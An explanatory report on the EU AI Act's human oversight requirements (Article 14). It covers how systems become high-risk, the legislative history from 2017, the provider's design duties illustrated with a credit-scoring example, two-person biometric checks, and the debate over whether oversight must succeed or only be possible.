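# Human oversight requirements for AI and robots in European policy

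## What is human oversight, and which systems must have it?

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system in use by people able to understand, correct or stop it. European Union law will require it for AI systems in a list of sensitive uses, including hiring. A typical ranking tool reads CVs, compares them with a job description or past hiring records, and gives the recruiter a score for each applicant or a list of the five best. The recruiter can look further down the list, overrule the ranking or add other candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives this example and notes that the ranking is still a primary input to the decision, and that applicants of one gender, or applicants with disabilities, could be ranked at the bottom or left out. The recruiter has the power to correct this, and the oversight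 rules are meant to ensure that the recruiter can use that power in practice.

The main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its human oversight requirement for high-risk systems does not apply yet.

People can stand in different positions towards such a system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers that the Commission had appointed, named three of them in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019:

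- **Human in the loop.** An output takes effect only after a person acts. No applicant receives a rejection until the recruiter has confirmed it. The group described this as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, and thought it impossible or undesirable in many cases.
- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The tool sends out interview invitations on its own, and the recruiter watches the results and pauses it if they look wrong. The group also counted intervention during the system's design under this heading.
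- **Human in command.** Someone has authority over whether, when and how to use the system at all. A head of personnel might decide that the firm will not rank applicants for senior posts by machine. The group wanted this person to consider the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects as well.

One firm can have all of these at once, with different people in each position. The group's guidelines were advice and bound nobody.

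### Who makes the rules and who must follow them

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and issues guidance on them. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, amends the proposals and votes on them. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the national governments sit, must agree to the same text. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the text means.

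The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Other duties fall on the deployer, the organisation or person using the system under their own authority for non-private purposes. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter is the overseer, the person the deployer assigns to carry out human oversight.

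An employer can become a provider under the Act without writing any software. Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report (2026) give the example of a firm that uses a general-purpose AI tool to sift CVs. Because this changes the tool's purpose to a high-risk one, the Act treats the firm as the provider, with much heavier duties.

### The two routes to high-risk status

The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 either through its use (Annex III) or through product safety law (Annex I).

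Annex III of the AI Act lists particular high-risk uses within eight areas. The list is exhaustive, so operating in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Commission can change the list only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and only under conditions that the Act sets. The examples below come from the Act, the Commission's draft and a law firm's commentary on that draft, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

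| Area in Annex III | High-risk | Outside the class, or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Searching CCTV footage for a fugitive by their gait | Checking a traveller's face against the photo in their own passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Tools that only inform operators or optimise performance |
| Education | Deciding on admission; scoring exams | Running feedback to learners that leads to no grade |
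| Employment | Ranking applicants; deciding on promotion or dismissal | Scheduling interviews |
| Essential services | Credit scores for individuals; eligibility for benefits; priority of emergency calls | Assessing a company's credit from its balance sheet |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of reoffending | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
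| Migration and borders | Helping officials to examine asylum or visa applications | Scanning visa files and sorting the papers into fixed folders |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge to apply the law to the facts; influencing how people vote | Anonymising court decisions |

Whether a system is high-risk on this route depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission reads all of these together. A provider that advertises high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by excluding them in its terms of service. A general-purpose system may also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as fit for almost anything, particularly where a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable.

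Annex I instead lists EU product safety laws, including those on toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before it goes on sale. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside body if it follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance. In the European Commission's reading, the system is still high-risk if the manufacturer takes that option.

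A component can be a safety component because it is designed to perform a safety function or because its failure could endanger people. A system that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown is designed for safety. A system that times the closing of lift doors may be meant only to make the lift efficient, but the Commission also counts it as a safety component because a fault could injure someone. Similarly, software that tunes combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. Software that learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule is not, because its failure would only leave the home cold or raise the heating bill. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page mentions AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product that qualifies.

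The Commission wrote those examples before the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance no longer automatically bring high-risk duties if their failure creates no risk to health or safety. The gas appliance would probably still qualify under that test.

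The AI Act's own oversight requirement does not always apply to systems that are high-risk through the product route. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to the products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, and the Omnibus has also left machinery under its own safety law.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk under Annex III. The annex classifies systems by their purpose, and a tool for ranking job applicants has that purpose even if a recruiter can reject its rankings. The Commission adds that Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk. Exempting systems that have a human reviewer would defeat this requirement, because a provider could use the recruiter's involvement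 to avoid having to make the recruiter's supervision workable.

Several examples in the draft show a more practical reason why the Commission gives the reviewer's formal power so little weight. In one, software runs background checks on applicants and labels them low, medium or high risk. An employer with many applications may drop the "high risk" ones before anyone opens the files. The Commission notes that human review is formally part of this process, but in practice the labels heavily influence who advances. In another, caseworkers at an employment agency rely on a system's rankings to get through their caseload. For decisions about existing staff, the Commission reads the Act's words "make decisions" as covering cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. These examples are hypothetical, and how far reviewers actually defer to such outputs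 is an empirical question.

Article 6(3) nevertheless offers providers a way out of Annex III, which the Commission calls the filter. It depends on the task the system performs. A provider can exempt a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished text;
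- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review (a check for anomalies in a teacher's grading is the Act's own example);
- it prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim.

According to the Commission, the system typically has no material influence on the outcome in any of these cases. Human involvement can matter here, but only as evidence of what task the system performs. If an official completes an assessment before the system runs, that helps to show that the system only refines finished work. Adding a person to review a machine's recommendation does not show this.

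Small differences in what a tool does can determine whether it is high-risk. Software that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, while software that scores the same CVs is high-risk. A tool that drafts a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also determines the qualifications.

Two further limits make the filter hard to use in hiring. It never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, reliability or behaviour. Most tools that score individual applicants would be excluded for that reason alone. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting a ranking tool into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission assesses connected parts as one system if their joint output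 materially influences a decision about someone. It applies the same approach to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions.

Providers apply the filter themselves. They must document their reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can re-examine the classification and fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules. A valid exemption frees both provider and deployer from all of the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight.

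Some lawyers consider the Commission's reading of Article 6(3) strict. The article opens with a general statement that a system posing no significant risk of harm is not high-risk, and a provider might want to rely on that statement alone. Data Protection Report notes that the Commission appears to rule this out by treating the four conditions as exhaustive. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the article more generously, but Freshfields still expects the guidelines to shape supervisors' expectations and market practice.

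The guidelines are also still a draft. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and the Commission released them for comment on 19 May. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not seem to have published that version by early December, or the separate guidelines it has promised on how providers and deployers should carry out their high-risk duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a round-up of official work on the Act dated 24 November, mentions neither, but it does report a new draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some deployers will have to make.

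### When the duties apply, and why the dates moved

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

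Other parts of the Act already apply, including most of its bans on particular AI practices, which have applied since February 2025. But an employer who uses AI to rank job applicants in December 2026 has no duty under the Act to assign someone to oversee it. Other laws, such as data protection law, may already require a person to be involved.

Some older systems may stay outside the high-risk duties for longer. As the Act stood when the Commission published its draft, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 had to meet those duties only if its design later changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

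The legislators moved the dates mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Without harmonised standards, a provider has to work out for itself what a broadly worded requirement means for its product, and gets no presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The timeline also mentions difficulties in setting up the national authorities that are to enforce the Act. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

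## What did European institutions propose before the AI Act?

The AI Act's oversight requirement came out of seven years of resolutions, policy papers and drafts. The earliest was about robots and only loosely described the people in control of them.

### Robots, surgeons and kill switches

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on robots. The Commission can refuse such a request but must give its reasons. In the request, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), Parliament dealt largely with who should pay for the damage a robot causes, but it also said it was essential that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". It did not specify which humans should have this control or what they should be able to do.

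The members were more definite about medical robots, which medical device law now governs. These were to have only "supervised autonomy", meaning that a human surgeon would plan the treatment and make the final decision on carrying it out. The members also wanted minimum professional requirements for surgeons who use robots. This keeps a human involved in the decision to operate, but does much less to ensure oversight during the operation, when the surgeon might have to notice a fault and take over. The members did recognise that problem in driverless cars, where they called the driver's reaction time in an unplanned takeover vitally important and asked the industry for realistic figures.

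The resolution also mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey people and must not harm them. The members took these laws to be directed at the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. An annex offered more practical advice, including a model licence under which designers should build in obvious "kill switches" as far as reasonable design objectives allowed. That qualification matters for a robot that would drop a patient if someone cut its power.

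A voluntary code for robotics engineers, in the same annex, added the principle of reversibility. Under the code, a robot should have a model of which actions it can undo and how, so that a user can reverse the last action or a whole sequence. The European Parliament called reversibility a necessary condition of controllability. Neither an undo function nor a kill switch, which only prevents further actions, is much help after a mistake such as a wrong surgical incision.

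The members assumed that people could find out what a machine was doing. They believed it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form humans can understand. They also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. The requirements in later texts were less demanding.

### The White Paper's four forms of oversight

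The Commission addressed human oversight for AI in general. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace its thinking to a 2018 AI strategy. The strategy called for people to be able to retrace how a system reaches a decision, though it did not use the term "human oversight". In 2019 the Commission's expert group added its three modes of oversight (in the loop, on the loop and in command). The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so more testing could make up for weaker oversight.

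The next step was the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of policy options that it published for consultation on 19 February 2020. Human oversight was one of the requirements it considered for high-risk AI. The European Commission described four forms that oversight could take and gave examples of each:

1. **Approval beforehand.** The output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, for instance.
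2. **Review afterwards.** The output takes effect at once, but a person can intervene later. An AI system may process the rejection of a credit card application if human review is possible afterwards.
3. **Live monitoring.** A person watches the system in operation and can intervene or deactivate it in real time. A driverless car has a stop button or stop procedure for when a human decides that it is not driving safely.
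4. **Limits set at design.** The developers restrict what the system can do. A driverless car stops operating in low visibility, when its sensors may become less reliable, or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead.

The list was not meant to be complete, and the type and degree of oversight could vary with the use of the system and its effects on people.

The four forms differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. The benefits claim stays open until an official acts. The credit card refusal stands unless someone reviews it, and the example requires only that a review be possible. The car keeps driving unless someone intervenes. The distance rule applies even if nobody is paying attention, because the designers made the decision in advance. That is useful where a person would react too slowly, but it is debatable whether the rule counts as oversight when nobody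 is supervising the system in use.

The Commission's list also differs from the expert group's modes. Approval beforehand corresponds to human in the loop, and live monitoring to human on the loop. The list adds review after the event, which the group did not treat as a separate mode, and has no equivalent of human in command.

The White Paper also contained an early version of the division of duties between providers and deployers. The Commission proposed assigning each duty to whoever is best placed to address the risk, and noted that developers may have limited control over a system once others are using it.

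### Parliament's request for oversight "at any time"

Parliament responded on 20 October 2020 with a complete draft regulation, attached to a resolution that passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The summary in the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) lists "human-controlled" AI among the regulation's principles. Parliament wanted full human oversight of high-risk AI at any time, a demand that Silicon Republic also highlighted in its report on the vote. Parliament was particularly concerned about systems that keep learning. If such a system became dangerous, people were to disable its self-learning and restore full human control, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Parliament leads the way on first set of EU rules*.

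The Legal Affairs Committee had prepared the text under Iban García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist. Its version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), sets out minimum powers for deployers and users, however complex the technology. If the system risks breaking the law or the regulation's ethical principles, they should be able to trigger a fail-safe shutdown, alter or halt its operation, or return it to an earlier state in which it worked safely. This last power resembles the undo function of 2017.

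The committee had already weakened one demand before the vote. The first version, *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission* (copy from the civil liberties group Statewatch), would have let people retrieve control of any AI system "at any time". In the committee's October report, the same paragraph covers only high-risk systems and lets people retrieve control "when needed". "At any time" and "when needed" are compatible, since someone can watch a system constantly and take over only when there is cause, but that person then has to recognise the cause in time.

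The committee wanted public authorities to do more than keep the ability to intervene. AI should not autonomously make public-sector decisions that directly and significantly affect people's rights, and it should never replace humans in issuing judgments. Decisions on bail or probation should always involve meaningful human assessment. In recruitment, applicants would have to request a human review themselves. Employers would have to explain in writing how to do so, and the review could reverse an automated decision.

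The committee also wanted a national authority to assess whether a technology was high-risk, with the developer's own assessment as one input. The AI Act instead leaves the initial assessment to the provider.

The committee accepted in its report that it is not always possible to explain why a model has produced a particular result, although Parliament had insisted on such explanations in 2017. This makes the demand for "meaningful" review harder to meet, because a judge or official may have no way to check the system's reasoning, though they can still compare the result with the rest of the file.

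### How Article 14 changed between 2021 and 2024

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, with human oversight in Article 14. It wrote that the proposal took Parliament's resolution into account while respecting proportionality, among other principles. Parliament had called for "full human oversight at any time", whereas the proposal required high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

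On the same day, the Commission published a review of its wider AI plan. Griesel and Matschak report that the review ruled out AI as a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and left the final decision on medical treatment to a physician. The draft Article 14 contained no such general rule. The overseer had to be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, but an output could still take effect if the overseer did nothing. The exception was remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

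The Council and Parliament then amended the draft. The French and Czech governments, which chaired the Council in turn during 2022, each put forward two sets of changes to the oversight rules. Griesel and Matschak find that Parliament took up most of them in its own position of 14 June 2023. The negotiators' compromise became law in 2024. The main differences from the Commission's draft are these:

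| Subject | Commission's draft, April 2021 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer must be able to understand | "Fully", the system's capacities and limitations | "Properly", its relevant capacities and limitations |
| How strong oversight must be | Suited to the circumstances | Also proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | The same, but the system must halt in a safe state |
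| Confirming a remote biometric match | Two people | Two people separately, each with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| The overseer's qualifications | Mentioned only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble | A duty on the deployer to choose people with competence, training and authority, and to support them |

The change from "fully" to "properly" made the requirement more realistic. Even the developers of a large neural network cannot fully explain its behaviour, so a strict reading of the draft might have ruled out many systems. But "properly" is also vaguer. A recruiter might need to know that a ranking tool performs badly on CVs with career breaks, but not how it calculates the scores. Article 14 does not specify what such a person needs to know and what they can ignore.

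The final *Article 14* made the rule on biometric matches stricter by requiring two people to check each match separately, which makes it less likely that the second will simply agree with the first. But it also allows EU or national law to set the two-person check aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are some of the fields where a wrong match can do the most harm, and where the Commission, in its 2021 review, had wanted a human to make the final decision.

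Parliament strengthened the duties of deployers but did not get everything it asked for. Its 2023 position required overseers to be competent, properly qualified and trained, and to have the resources for effective supervision. The final text keeps competence and training, adds authority, and replaces "resources" with "support". Parliament also wanted providers to make overseers specifically aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The compromise replaced this with a general duty of AI literacy towards a provider's own staff and others who work on its behalf. Griesel and Matschak think this is sensible because a provider can only answer for people who follow its instructions. Article 14 still requires systems to be designed so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Parliament also proposed adding environmental harm to the risks that oversight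 should reduce, but the final text does not include it.

In a smaller amendment, the final text specifies that overseers must be natural persons. The draft referred to "individuals" in one paragraph but elsewhere gave oversight tasks to the "user", its word for the deployer, which could be a company. The German version of the draft was even more ambiguous.

Griesel and Matschak argue that the resulting rules are too flexible for systems that the law classes as high-risk. The rules do not set how many overseers a deployer needs or settle whether it may outsource the task. A provider must give "due consideration" to the knowledge it can expect of the deployer, but need not investigate what the deployer's staff actually know. The argument for flexibility is that the same article has to cover exam scoring, credit checks and gas monitoring, and a fixed number of overseers would make little sense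 across all of them.

Of the White Paper's four forms of human oversight, live monitoring with the ability to stop the system is the most visible in Article 14. Limits set at the design stage appear mainly in the Act's preamble, under which systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override.

The robots in the 2017 resolution were mostly covered by a separate proposed law, the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery products* (2021), which the European Commission published together with the AI Act draft. The Commission explained that the existing machinery rules assumed a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement, with the driver riding on the machine, walking beside it or steering it by remote control. Those rules set no requirements for autonomous machines, so the Commission proposed to revise them.

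### Autonomous weapons

Parliament also demanded human control over weapons. In its October 2020 report, the Legal Affairs Committee repeated Parliament's 2018 call for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons that can strike without meaningful human control. The committee wanted people to be able to detect when a military system went beyond its assigned mission and deactivate it, and wanted human intent behind any decision to use lethal force. In January 2021, the full Parliament called for an EU strategy to prohibit such weapons, as described in its *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. That vote was much closer, at 364 to 274 with 52 abstentions. The European Commission had left military AI out of its White Paper, which the committee regretted, and Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security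 purposes. Article 14 therefore does not apply to a weapon, although it can apply to a military system that someone also uses for a high-risk civilian purpose. Governments have discussed international rules for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference that year, but governments do not appear to have agreed on a treaty by early December.

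## What must the maker of a high-risk system build in?

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. A provider that sells a bank a credit-scoring system with no way to question or overrule a score would break this rule, however good the bank's staff are. The Digital Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

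*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's requirements for providers in Articles 9 to 15 into 87 obligations. Four raters classified each one as addressing an AI-specific risk, prescribing a process or requiring a document. They judged eight of the 12 obligations in Article 14 to be AI-specific, compared with 27 of all 87. The risks include unsuitable interfaces, overseers who do not understand the system and the lack of a stop function. The counts are approximate because the raters all had AI engineering or research backgrounds, worked at the same institution and agreed least often about which obligations were AI-specific.

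### What oversight is for

Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must consider both the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a provider that designs a score for small consumer loans should expect some loan officers to consult it for mortgages too.

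The paragraph emphasizes risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider therefore cannot leave a known flaw in its training data and rely on loan officers to catch the resulting errors. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, a law professor who wrote a commentary on Article 14, also warns against using a human overseer as an excuse to relax other safeguards.

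Many scholars justify oversight as a way to protect human autonomy. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act does not state this aim and refers to risks instead. The difference matters when a system is more accurate than the person checking it. Someone who values autonomy might still want the person to decide, but Article 14 gives a reason for oversight only if it reduces harm. The paper also argues that oversight can make decisions fairer, because a person can correct biased outputs, answer for the decision and respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. It concludes that the Act only partly supports these goals, in part because it lacks rules on oversight at the organisational level.

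### Built-in measures and measures for the deployer

The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A credit-scoring system that refuses applicants automatically needs closer monitoring than one that advises a loan officer, even if both use the same model. A wrong decision about a mortgage also usually does more harm than one about a phone instalment plan.

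In some cases a person might oversee only the overall pattern of decisions. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on salary increases, where the overseer checks that the results stay within a set level of parity without examining individual decisions. This check could reveal that women receive smaller increases than men, but it would not help an employee whose record contains a mistake. Such oversight also fits poorly with the fourth paragraph, under which an overseer should be able to override an output "in any particular situation".

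The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might prevent the software from sending a refusal until a loan officer has opened the file. A measure for the deployer might require a second officer to review every refusal of an applicant with a short credit history. In both cases, the provider has to identify the measure before the system goes on the market, so an instruction to "ensure appropriate oversight" would not be enough.

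The provider must build measures in only "when technically feasible". The article does not specify whether a feature that is possible but very expensive counts as feasible. It also does not give priority to either kind of measure, so a provider might be tempted to pass most of the work to its customers. Article 9 limits this option by requiring providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A provider would therefore have trouble justifying an instruction in the manual where a simple software lock would have worked. Providers must then control the risks that they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

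Some problems remain that only the deployer can address. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that a provider controls the interface and the instructions but not the overseer's workload or tiredness. Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties, including choosing and training overseers.

### The five abilities, applied to a credit score

The fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable overseers to do. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide with practical suggestions for each. The agency developed the guide in a pilot programme with companies and offers it as non-binding help until harmonised standards are available.

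Suppose a bank buys a system that estimates how likely an applicant is to default within a year. The system recommends refusal if the estimate is above 8%. A self-employed translator who moved to the country 14 months ago applies for a loan and receives an estimate of 14%. A loan officer oversees the system.

**Understanding and monitoring the system.** The officer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and detect when it is not working properly. The provider therefore needs to supply test results for different groups of applicants and a plain account of known weaknesses. In this case, the instructions might explain that the training data included few people with less than two years of local credit history, and the screen could flag the translator's file for that reason. The officer also needs a display of how the system behaves over time. If the share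 of refusals jumps from 20% to 35% in a week, a data source may have failed, but nobody could see that jump from a single file.

A provider may not have all this information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff to examine hiring systems that use another company's general-purpose model. The provider of such a system is responsible for its compliance but can struggle to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. The deployer may then find it hard to oversee the system. The same could happen with a credit-scoring system built on such a model.

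As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the requirement to help overseers stay aware of automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat it as a duty to print a warning. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice them. The provider would build this mode, and the bank would use it in training and before launch. It should work only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could harm a real applicant.

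The provider could also design the interface so that the officer records a provisional opinion before seeing the estimate. Laux and Ruschemeier mention measures that researchers have proposed against racial and gender bias in courts, such as on-screen reminders of human fallibility, a slower pace, simpler tasks and records that may show a pattern over many decisions. Such measures could also make officers so suspicious of the system that they reject sound recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may deliberately tolerate this mistake more readily than over-reliance, since it names automation bias but not the tendency to distrust algorithms.

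**Interpreting the output.** The officer needs to know that 14% describes a group of applicants. If the system is well calibrated, about 14 in 100 applicants with this estimate will default. AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, use language suited to the reader and include counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the output. The system might show that the translator's estimate would have been 7% with two years of local credit history. The officer would then know that the short history raised the estimate, and could ask for records from the translator's previous country. The counterfactual describes only how the model behaves, so it does not prove that the translator is a safe borrower. Corrêa and colleagues also caution that explanations can make people rely on a system too much.

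**Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output.** The officer must also be free not to use the system in a particular case, so the provider has to supply a way to complete an application without a score. The provider also has to supply an override that changes the outcome. If the officer approves the translator's loan after reading the foreign records, the software must send that approval, not its own recommendation, to the department that pays out the money. Reversal is harder if the bank has already sent a refusal, because the software then has to reopen the application and correct the refusal in every place it was sent. AESIA wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the action the person took.

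**Intervening or stopping the system.** The provider must supply a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state depends on the product. Suppose the officer investigates the rise in refusals and finds that the system has been counting some debts twice. The stop function should prevent new recommendations, keep pending applications in a queue and pass them to staff. It would be unsafe for the software to refuse or approve all pending applications. AESIA wants every system to have a means of immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the service.

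### What "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open

The provider has to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can adapt them to different people. AESIA, for instance, expects a system to give technicians and non-technical staff similar information, worded differently for each group.

It is less clear whether a provider may leave out an ability. Sometimes it has a good reason to. Automatic emergency braking, for example, happens too quickly for anyone to correct, although a person might adjust its sensitivity beforehand (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*). But the five abilities exist to implement the first paragraph, which requires effective oversight without this qualification. A provider that omits an override only to save money would probably violate that paragraph.

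Laux and Ruschemeier attribute some of the uncertainty to the Act's mix of two legal traditions. Product safety law requires a product's risk to be acceptable, while fundamental rights law aims to protect each person's rights as far as possible. A provider might consider a brief explanation proportionate because the credit system makes few mistakes overall. A court could give more weight to the applicant who was wrongly refused and whose loan officer had too little information to notice the mistake.

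The provider makes this judgement first. For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, it also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It must document how the system meets the requirements, and a market surveillance authority can later disagree.

### Two people must confirm a remote biometric match

Under the fifth paragraph, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover a system that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

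Separate verification can greatly reduce errors. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always follows it, the rate remains one in ten. The real figure will often be in between, since a blurred photograph can mislead two people in the same way. An engineer could give each reviewer a separate account, hide their answers from each other and keep the match locked until both have confirmed it. Under Article 12, the system's logs must identify the people who verified the results.

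The exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses needs a basis in EU or national law, so a police force cannot drop the second check just because it is short of staff. Protection can also differ between member states.

The case for the exception is mainly about time and staff. Police looking for an abducted child in a railway station may lose the child while they wait for a second reviewer, and a small border post may have only one trained officer at night. A match may also only start an inquiry, since an officer can ask for identity documents before doing anything more serious.

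But a mistake in these fields can lead to arrest, detention or deportation. Searches of large databases also produce many false matches. If a system wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of a million faces will return about ten false matches. The Act does not define "disproportionate", and the governments that benefit from faster checks can write the national exemptions.

The Act's preamble weakens the staffing argument by allowing the two reviewers to come from different organisations, so a border post could send the image to a colleague elsewhere. The preamble also suggests that automatic logging of the two checks could be enough, which limits the paperwork. The argument about time is stronger, but only for emergencies, since an asylum office usually has time for a second person to look at a match. A national law could therefore let police act on one confirmation in an emergency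 and require the second soon afterwards, though the Act does not oblige it to be this narrow. Even where an exemption applies, the rest of Article 14 and the Act's separate limits on police use of biometric identification still apply.

### Risk management, instructions and logs

Article 14 depends on several other duties of the provider. Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and identify its known and foreseeable risks. Schnitzer and colleagues find that all 18 obligations in that article concern process, which leaves providers to work out the specific risks themselves. Through this process, the provider of the credit system should discover that the system treats recent immigrants unfairly. The provider would first try to improve the data and the model, then decide what a loan officer can do about the remaining errors, and finally judge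 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's limitations, the oversight measures and the tools for interpreting outputs in the instructions for use. If the instructions do not mention the problem with short credit histories, the loan officer has little reason to question the translator's score.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, including those that help identify situations where it may present a risk. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet this duty and still be of little use to an overseer if it does not show what the recorded events mean and how they relate to each other. For example, a line containing a time, a user number and the figure 0.14 does not explain why the bank refused the translator. A useful record would link the estimate to the data and model version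 that produced it, the system's recommendation and the officer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could also check the logged times of decisions for signs of inattention, such as an officer who confirms hundreds of refusals within seconds of opening each file.

### Must oversight succeed, or only be possible?

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 14 demands. Much of its wording is about possibility. People must be "enabled" to do certain things, and the system must be one they "can" oversee. The Commission's non-binding online summary similarly describes systems "designed to allow human oversight". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act's general aim as preserving the possibility of intervention. A practical argument for this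 reading is that a provider cannot make a bank's employees pay attention.

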